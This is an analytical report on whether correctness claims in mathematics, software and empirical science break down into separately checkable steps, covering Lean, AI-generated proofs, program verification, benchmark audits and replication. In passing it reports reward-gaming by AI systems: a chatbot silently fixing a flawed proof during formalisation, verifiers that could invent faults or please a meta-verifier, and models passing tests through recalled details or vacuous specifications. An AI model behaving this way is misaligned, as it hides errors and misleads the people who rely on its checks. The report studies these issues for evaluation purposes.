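A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, which are all its divisors except itself. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Whether any odd number is perfect is a very old and hard question. Suppose someone formalises it in Lean but leaves out the word "proper". Every number above 1 is divisible by itself and 1, so the sum of its divisors exceeds the number. A two-line proof then shows that no odd number above 1 is "perfect", and Lean would rightly accept it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and that a person has to confirm that this statement is the real problem.

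Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is usually a much smaller task than following the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists spent about two weeks assessing it and checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof. The task was even smaller for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the conjecture. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

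But a short statement can depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem means. Some of Lean's conventions would also surprise an outsider. Division by zero gives zero, for example, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. Although experts know about these conventions, they are examples of why the person who checks the statement must know both the mathematics and the formal language.

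A proof can be correct without being new or useful. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed. A proof assistant would not have detected this, because the proofs were correct.

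### Why mathematicians trust prose

Mathematicians established nearly everything they know without formal proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that belief in a theorem comes from what a community does with it. Colleagues hear the argument at a blackboard, referees read it, and other people simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. If the theorem is false, someone is likely to run into a problem at one of these stages. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston similarly argued that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments.

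This is hard to square with the arithmetic above, which implies that most long proofs should fail if each stands for a formal proof with thousands of steps and people make mistakes. In *Reliability of Mathematical Inference* (2021), Jeremy Avigad keeps the view that a correct proof is one that could be made formal, and explains how mathematical practice makes success likely. Mathematicians divide proofs into lemmas that can stand alone, test claims on examples, and reach the same result by different approaches. These practices add what this report calls a cable to the proof's chain of steps. A slip in one line then matters less, because an expert who knows why the theorem should be true can usually repair it. For the same reason, a referee can do good work without checking every line.

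Step-by-step checking nearly failed for the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 300 pages of text and extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Nobody could trace the remaining doubt to a particular step, so Hales could not resolve it by answering an objection. Instead, he began a project to formalise the proof, which his team finished in 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and colleagues, 2017) reports that one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team also corrected mistakes in the original text,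 none of which invalidated the theorem.

### A disputed step in the abc proof

The abc conjecture concerns sums such as 3 + 125 = 128, where the numbers have no common factor. The primes that divide them are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, and 128 is unusually large by comparison. Roughly, the conjecture is that such cases are rare. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove it using a theory of his own that few others could follow.

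Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in 2018 discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. In *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture* (2018), they located the problem in the proof of a single statement, Corollary 3.12 of his third paper on the proof. They argued that once one identifies several copies of the real numbers consistently, the crucial inequality becomes empty. Mochizuki replied that they had merged objects his theory has to keep apart. A journal published by his institute printed the papers in 2021, but most specialists elsewhere remained unconvinced.

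In a debate, this would count as success up to the last move. The critics found the step they thought was false and said why, so the argument was not obfuscated. But a judge could not have settled the dispute by looking at that step alone, because the two sides disagreed about what it meant, and the prose didn't show how much its meaning depended on hundreds of pages of definitions. A formal proof that both sides accepted as a faithful translation of the argument would decide whether the inequality follows. A failed attempt to write one would prove little, since Mochizuki could blame the translation.

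### The machine-written proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. According to the theorem, a fluid driven by a smooth outside force can start at rest and reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official prize problem includes this case, but most people who refer to the problem mean the case with no outside force.

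The prose version of the proof is 166 pages long. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) then compared the prose with the Lean code and found that they do not match. In one lemma, the prose bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the prose and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

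A simpler example from the same paper shows how this happens. The authors gave a chatbot a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original equals 1 and the product equals −1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, which proves the theorem but leaves the error in the written proof undetected. A system that succeeds whenever the code passes has an incentive to replace a bad argument with a good one in this way.

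Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's prose contains an error. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). This is good evidence for the theorem but much weaker evidence for any particular lemma in OpenAI's paper. Formalisation can still improve the prose if someone uses the results to correct it. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) states that its text has been corrected wherever the formal version exposed an error or a missing condition, although there too the formal proof argues differently from the text at several points.

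OpenAI's next release was much less uniform. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after putting about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest have only prose arguments. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and, with it, a construction that the other two used. It also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

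Independent checking since then has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs without Lean versions. His expectation is reasonable, because the social process that De Millo and his colleagues described depends on people wanting to read and reuse a proof. That process is hard to sustain for several hundred papers at once, some of them barely readable.

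### Models that criticise proofs

Another approach is to train AI systems to check prose proofs directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which one component writes proofs and another, the verifier, checks them. The verifier lists each proof's faults and scores it: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Human experts had scored an initial set of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for matching their scores.

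The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the low score it deserved and inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether each alleged fault exists and justifies the score. They observe that this is easier than finding faults from scratch, which makes sense because a specific complaint identifies what to check. Li and colleagues call this "debate-like". When the meta-verifier's ratings were added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so the figure may partly reflect the verifier learning to write criticism that the meta-verifier rates highly.

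The results on competition problems are better evidence, because human experts graded them. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For both results, it used many attempts and up to 64 separate checks of each proof. These proofs are short enough for experts to grade with confidence. On research-length proofs, 64 checks by one model could all miss the same subtle gap, and there would be no kernel to catch it.

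### Mathematics on the five tests

A formal proof completely passes the first three tests, because a machine can check every leaf and every step in isolation, and logic fixes the combining rule in advance. It completely fails the test of sensitivity, but this does no harm as long as the machine checks everything. Few other kinds of argument share its advantage on coverage. Once a conclusion follows from the axioms, no further fact can change that, so an opponent cannot defeat the proof by pointing to something it left out. People must still judge whether the formal statement says what was meant, though this usually involves a few pages instead of a thousand.

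Prose proofs break down less cleanly than formal ones. Only specialists can check the individual steps, and a step may depend on more than it cites, as the abc dispute shows. How the steps combine is just as clear, but an unnoticed error in one step can invalidate the whole proof. Mathematicians reduce this risk by understanding the result in several ways. That understanding takes years to develop, and more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release have neither it nor a formal proof.

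## How far does the correctness of code break down?

Suppose a library charges 20 pence for each day a book is late, and a programmer writes code that applies this rule. A burst pipe shuts the library for a week, and readers who couldn't return their books are charged £1.40 per book. The program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do, but it doesn't do what the library and its readers need, because nobody considered unexpected closures when they wrote the rule.

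The claim that a program meets its specification is mathematical, and it can break down into separately checkable claims as cleanly as a theorem does. There is often no such breakdown for the claim that a program does what its users need, because that depends on circumstances nobody has listed, and different users may want incompatible things.

### Before and after each line

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a method for proving that a program meets its specification. The basic unit of Hoare logic is the triple {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. It means that if *P* is true before the piece of code *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. Here is a program that finds the largest number in a list of *n* numbers, where ":=" means "becomes":

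```
m := a[1]
for i from 2 to n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
```

The precondition is that the list contains at least one number. The postcondition is that *m* is in the list and no number in the list is larger. Since the loop can run any number of times, the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. A suitable one is "*m* is the largest of the first *i* − 1 numbers".

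- If the list is not empty, *m* ends up as its largest number.
  - At the start of the first pass, *m* is the largest of the first 1 number. (Line 1)
  - If the invariant is true at the start of a pass, *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers at the end of it.
    - If *a*[*i*] > *m*, the last line runs and *m* becomes *a*[*i*].
    - Otherwise *m* stays as it is, and is still the largest.
  - When the loop ends, it has covered all *n* numbers.

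Each kind of instruction has its own rule. For a statement to be true after "*m* := *a*[*i*]", it must be true beforehand with *a*[*i*] written in place of *m*. So "*a*[*i*] is the largest of the first *i* numbers" must be true before the last line runs, and this follows from the invariant and *a*[*i*] > *m*. Two pieces of code fit together if the postcondition of one guarantees the precondition of the next. Once this program has been verified, anyone who uses it in a larger one can rely on its precondition and postcondition and ignore its code. A triple doesn't guarantee that the code finishes, so proving that takes a separate argument.

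A machine can check all of this, but somebody has to find the invariant first. Language models have been worse at this than at programming. *VeriContest* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,006 programming tasks in Rust, with expert-validated specifications. Even when given the specification and correct code, GPT-5.5 completed the proof for only 13.95% of tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes writing the code, by contrast, as "almost solved".

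### Leaving the rest of memory alone

Hoare's original rules can fail when two names refer to the same place in memory. Suppose *p* and *q* each hold the address of a bank balance, and a piece of code adds £10 to the balance at *p*. The balance at *q* stays the same only if *p* and *q* are different addresses. A proof that the deposit changes nothing else would have to show that the balance at *p* doesn't overlap with anything else the program stores.

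John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others solved this problem around 2000 with separation logic. It adds the expression *P* ∗ *R*, which means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with *P* true of one and *R* true of the other. The frame rule then states:

> If {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, then {*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*}.

In the example, *P* is "the balance at *p* is £100", *Q* is "the balance at *p* is £110" and *R* is "the balance at *q* is £50". Verifying the deposit requires looking at only one address, however much other memory *R* describes. The rule works because a triple in separation logic also guarantees that *C* accesses no existing memory outside the part that *P* describes. The rule also requires that *C* not change any variable that appears in *R*. The rule would be false with an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, because *p* and *q* could then be the same address.

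Separation logic allows local checks, but the proofs still need a lot of bookkeeping. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested language models with VeriFast, a checker based on this logic. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the pre- and postconditions, yet only 31.4% of their attempts passed the checker.

### Where local checks fail

Suppose two parts of a program run at the same time and each deposits £10 in the same account. Both read a balance of £100, both add £10, and both write £110, so one deposit disappears. Each part would be correct if it ran alone. Later versions of separation logic can handle such cases by controlling which part of the program may use each piece of memory, but the proofs are much harder. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017)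 describes verifying concurrent software with shared memory as extremely challenging. None of the three teams whose systems it examined attempted it.

An ordinary triple also doesn't cover how long the code takes. A password checker that compares one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch always gives the right answer, but an attacker can time its replies to learn how many letters he has guessed correctly.

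Security is often a property of the whole system. To show that a program keeps a secret, one has to prove that an outsider can't distinguish two runs with different secrets. Two secure programs can also be insecure together. For example, one program can safely send encrypted messages and another can safely publish random numbers, but together they expose the messages if the published numbers are the encryption keys. A proof of security can still consist of small steps, but someone has to state and prove a theorem about the system as a whole.

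### What tests check

Most programmers rely on tests. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program above should return 7, but a program that always returns the last number would also pass. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition. Tests can't do this even for a program that adds two 64-bit numbers, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Each passed test therefore adds evidence that the program is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on who chose the tests. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 solutions to a standard set of problems. Of these, 92.6% passed the original tests, but only 77.4% passed a larger set of tests for the same problems.

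The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

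In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never named, so working solutions that called it something else failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three. The auditors chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate is not an estimate for the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the set would be flawed.

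A model can also pass a flawed test by remembering a detail that the problem description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some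 of the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

A computer can reliably check whether a program passes a test, but without a correct specification it cannot check the more important claim that passing the test shows the program works. In both benchmarks, people had to read the descriptions and decide what was fair to expect, and they did not always agree.

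### Bugs in verified systems

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the central program that controls which other programs may use which parts of the machine. In 2009 its developers proved that its C code does exactly what its specification requires. They have since shown for some versions that the binary code that runs on the processor matches the C code, and that the specification enforces security properties.

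seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what these proofs take for granted. The developers assume that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as advertised, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The proof of confidentiality excludes leaks through timing. Within these limits the record is very good. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own account, though the contrast is informative because the same people wrote and tested both. They also still test the verified code, to find out whether the specification describes what they actually wanted.

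Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it did not |
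| Specifications | 2 | A check for consistency was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

The protocols are notoriously difficult, and the researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in them. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but verification seems to work where people apply it. One of the shim-layer bugs involved a function generated from verified code. The proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

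The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops the system from executing the same request twice, and the altered system still passed verification. A bank using such a system could pay a bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates, and that the application could handle them. No proof could settle this disagreement, because it was about what users were entitled to expect.

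### Can anyone prove that a program will work?

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can't guarantee what a program will do when it runs. Proofs are about abstract objects, such as an algorithm or a text in a programming language with defined rules, but a running program is a physical process, and we can only learn how a physical process will behave through observation.

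The article provoked angry letters from verification researchers, who replied that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in 1989 that the same gap between a model and the physical thing exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and has to check separately whether the model fits the bridge. seL4's developers accept the point, and note that a cosmic ray can change the contents of memory despite their proofs.

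Fetzer's argument is sound, but verification is still useful. Whether a program will run correctly depends on whether it is correct in the model and whether the machine matches the model. A proof can make the first almost certain, which leaves fewer assumptions to test. The bugs in the shim layers show why those assumptions need testing. Most came from programmers' mistaken beliefs about networks and disks rather than from rare faults such as cosmic ray strikes. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools to check these assumptions, and the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

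### When a language model writes the specification

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that a machine could check. At least one of the nine models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, on 44% in Verus, a checker for Rust, and on 27% in Lean. When the researchers inspected a small random sample of the successes, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from the originals.

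The danger is greater when the model also writes the specification, since a weak one is easier to satisfy. Vempaty and colleagues give an example for the program that finds the largest number, a postcondition requiring only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives an even weaker example, a generated check that the length of a list is at least zero, which every list passes.

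To see how common the problem is, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method by Yue Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in which a model writes a program in Dafny before translating it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 solutions mentioned above. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program finishes, but not whether it gives the right answer. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model may have copied it, so the result is weak evidence about what models can do. It is still strong evidence that code can count as "verified" when very little about it has been checked.

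Their own system requires every verified component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faulty translation or faulty tests could also explain some failures. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also had specifications that passed a direct check.

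If the code is already wrong, a model that reads it may write the mistake into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that this could happen even when the model also had the requirement in plain English, and that better prompts did not fully prevent it. A partial remedy is to check that the specification rejects wrong answers, though somebody still has to know which answers are wrong. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 used failures of this test to correct its specifications for all four programs where the researchers tried it.

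### Code on the five tests

The claim that a program meets its specification breaks down almost as cleanly as a formal proof in mathematics. The two rate the same on leaf claims, the combining rule and sensitivity. Each step is local if the code runs in sequence and the frame rule applies, but much less local if the claim involves concurrency, timing or security. The tree covers everything the specification requires, as long as the assumptions about the machine are true.

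The claim that a program does what its users need breaks down much less cleanly. Tests and reviews can support it, but the SWE-bench audits show that tests are often wrong, even after experts have approved them. Features that work separately can interfere with each other, and there is no agreed rule for trading speed against safety or one user's wishes against another's. One forgotten requirement, such as not paying a bill twice, can make the program unacceptable. Coverage is the most serious weakness, because nobody can list every circumstance in which people will use the program.

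## How far does support for a scientific claim break down?

A verified program can still crash because its developers made false assumptions about the network or the disk. Scientific claims depend on similar assumptions at every level, and the data alone often can't show whether those assumptions are true.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams of researchers whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and of the referees those players had played under during their careers. Most teams answered yes. The table lists some of the claims behind that answer.

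| Part of the argument | Claim | Could a non-expert with the data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two people who rated skin tone from photographs mostly agreed | Yes, by comparing their ratings |
| Measurement | A rating from a photograph matches what a referee sees during a match | No |
| Data handling | The analysis leaves out only the 467 players without a photograph | Yes, by counting |
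| Data handling | Leaving them out does not distort the result | Only partly, because their skin tone is unknown |
| Statistical model | The analysis code produces the published figure | Yes, by running it |
| Statistical model | The model allows for the same player appearing in many rows | No, this takes a statistician |
| Rival explanations | Dark-skinned players do not play more often in positions that attract red cards | Yes, by counting |
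| Rival explanations | Dark-skinned players do not commit more serious fouls | No, and an expert couldn't either, because the data do not describe the fouls |
| Background theory | Any difference that remains comes from the referees' decisions | No |

Most of the claims a non-expert can check are about what the researchers did with their numbers, and most of the others are about how those numbers relate to football.

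For many published findings, a reader could not even rerun the analysis. Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, took a random sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and found that data were available for only 24%. They reran the analysis for 143 papers, including some whose data they had to rebuild from the original sources. About 54% gave exactly the published result, and about 74% came at least close to it. Results were reproduced more often when the journal required authors to share data, so this part of the support for a claim is fairly easy to improve.

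### When a prediction fails

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis on its own. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951. The Duhem-Quine argument runs as follows:

1. A hypothesis implies an observable prediction only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work.
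2. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions cannot all be true.
3. Logic does not say which of them is false.
4. Anyone can therefore keep the hypothesis, without contradiction, by rejecting an auxiliary assumption.

This is an argument for holism about evidence. A scientist whose prediction has failed knows that something is wrong but doesn't know what it is, much like a debater facing an obfuscated argument.

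When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in another assumption used to make the prediction. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravity and the assumption that they knew of every large body nearby. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law, rejected that assumption, and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted position.

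In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than it should under Newton's law, and he again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers called the proposed planet Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Newton's law turned out to be wrong this time. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century without an extra planet.

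Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so a judge who examined only his reasoning could not have told the good inference from the bad one. But astronomers could look for an unknown planet through a telescope without first deciding whether Newton was right. The main reply to Duhem and Quine is that scientists can often test an auxiliary assumption separately in this way, and then it is no longer reasonable to blame whichever claim one likes least.

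A surprising measurement can sometimes be tested by checking its parts separately. In September 2011, a collaboration of physicists called OPERA reported timing neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, over the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to have arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Either special relativity was wrong or there was a mistake in the distance, the clocks or the cables. In February 2012 the collaboration announced that it had found a loose fibre-optic cable, which made the neutrinos seem early, and a clock fault with a smaller effect in the opposite direction. A neighbouring detector allowed a separate test that didn't depend on whether relativity was right. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes crossed both detectors, and comparing their timings showed that OPERA's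 had been off by about 73 nanoseconds for more than three years.

Most physicists had suspected the equipment from the start. In 1987, neutrinos and light from an exploding star reached Earth within hours of each other after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. The comparison was not conclusive, because the 1987 neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

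The philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979 how probability theory can divide the blame for a failed prediction. Suppose a physicist is 90% sure of a theory and 60% sure of her equipment. She treats the two as independent, and thinks the prediction is equally likely to fail whichever is at fault. After the failure, her confidence in the theory drops only to 78%, while her confidence in the equipment drops to 13%. But a colleague who starts with the two figures reversed will blame the theory, and the calculation can't determine whose starting figures are better.

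Separate tests also rest on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the neighbouring detector had a reliable clock. Duhem and Quine are therefore right that no observation is free of assumptions, but that doesn't make every assumption equally doubtful. When several very different kinds of equipment agree, it is much harder to blame the result on the equipment.

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

The French physicist Jean Perrin used this kind of agreement to argue that atoms exist. In *Les Atomes* (1913), he compared different ways of estimating Avogadro's number, roughly the number of molecules in 18 grams of water. One method was to count tiny grains of resin at different heights in a liquid. Others used the random drift of such grains, the blue of the sky, or the helium that radioactive substances give off. His results all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern figure is 6.02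 × 10²³. If matter were not made of molecules, it would be a remarkable coincidence for such different methods to agree.

This is a cumulative argument with very low sensitivity. Suppose there are thirteen methods and a judge would be convinced if any nine were sound. Five would have to fail before she changed her mind, so the fractional block sensitivity is 13/5, or 2.6, compared with about 4 for Alice's 66 supporting papers out of 99.

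In *The Perils of Perrin, in the Hands of Philosophers* (2009), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that each calculation already depends on the assumption that molecules exist. In his view, Perrin showed that scientists could measure the quantities in the molecular theory consistently, but not that molecules exist. Most scientists think such consistency would be inexplicable if molecules did not exist. Van Fraassen's objection still identifies a real weakness in this kind of argument, because the branches may share an assumption, and all thirteen branches fail if that assumption is false.

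The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil move through air. His 1913 value was about 0.6% too low, largely because the accepted figure for the viscosity of air was wrong. Repeating the experiment with the same figure would have reproduced the error, and checking his calculations would not have revealed it. Physicists discovered the fault around 1930, when a method using X-rays gave a higher charge.

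Shared data can have the same effect, for example when twenty papers all analyse one national survey that missed people without telephones.

Publication bias is harder to detect because the evidence of it is missing. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each test a drug that does nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. About 25 laboratories will find a significant benefit by chance, and another 25 a significant harm. If only the first 25 publish, a reader will find 25 independent papers that agree. Each could be honest and free of mistakes, so checking a random sample of them would not reveal the bias. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. That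 success rate is suspiciously high, even though researchers may be good at choosing hypotheses.

### Twenty-nine analyses of the same data

The 29 teams that studied red cards had the same data and question but reached different conclusions. Twenty found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards. The typical team estimated that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Individual estimates ranged from 11% lower to nearly three times as high. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. They also rated one another's methods, and the higher-rated analyses did not agree any more closely.

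In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Felix Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had been deciding whether to accept gambles. They asked each team whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions of the brain. No two teams processed the data in the same way. The teams broadly agreed on four hypotheses, with about 84% confirming one and about 6% confirming each of the other three. Between 21% and 37% confirmed each of the remaining five. Teams that reached different conclusions often had very similar underlying maps of brain activity, so much of the disagreement came from the later steps, in which they chose a threshold and decided exactly where a region begins and ends.

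The conclusion can change when a researcher replaces one defensible choice with another, even if no sub-claim is false. Checking each step locally would not solve this problem, and the test of sensitivity would not reveal it. The tree lacks a claim that other reasonable analyses would give the same answer.

Researchers can test that claim with a multiverse analysis, in which they run many reasonable analyses and report all the results. This makes the argument more like a cable, though people still have to agree on which analyses are reasonable, and a fault in the data will affect all of them. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, in which at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published claims. It recommends against assuming that a result from a single analysis would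 hold up under a different one.

### What counts as a successful replication?

A replication tests a published claim with new evidence, either by repeating the study or by using data the original researchers did not use. The largest recent effort was SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that also produced the work on reproducibility and robustness described above. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

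The SCORE teams attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Other researchers reviewed their plans in advance, and the typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original one. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and followed the same pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

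That 49% depends on how success is defined. The SCORE teams compared thirteen definitions, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The most generous definition pools the new data with the old, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a replication can fail by finding an effect that is too large. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues requires a single agreed combining rule, but the SCORE teams had thirteen for the relatively narrow question of whether two studies match.

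The Duhem-Quine argument also applies to replications, because none is exact. Suppose an American study from 2009 showed its participants a picture of President Obama. Somebody who repeats it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and the original researchers can blame either choice if the result is different. This objection is sometimes fair, but it is also convenient, so it should carry more weight if the researchers said beforehand which details mattered.

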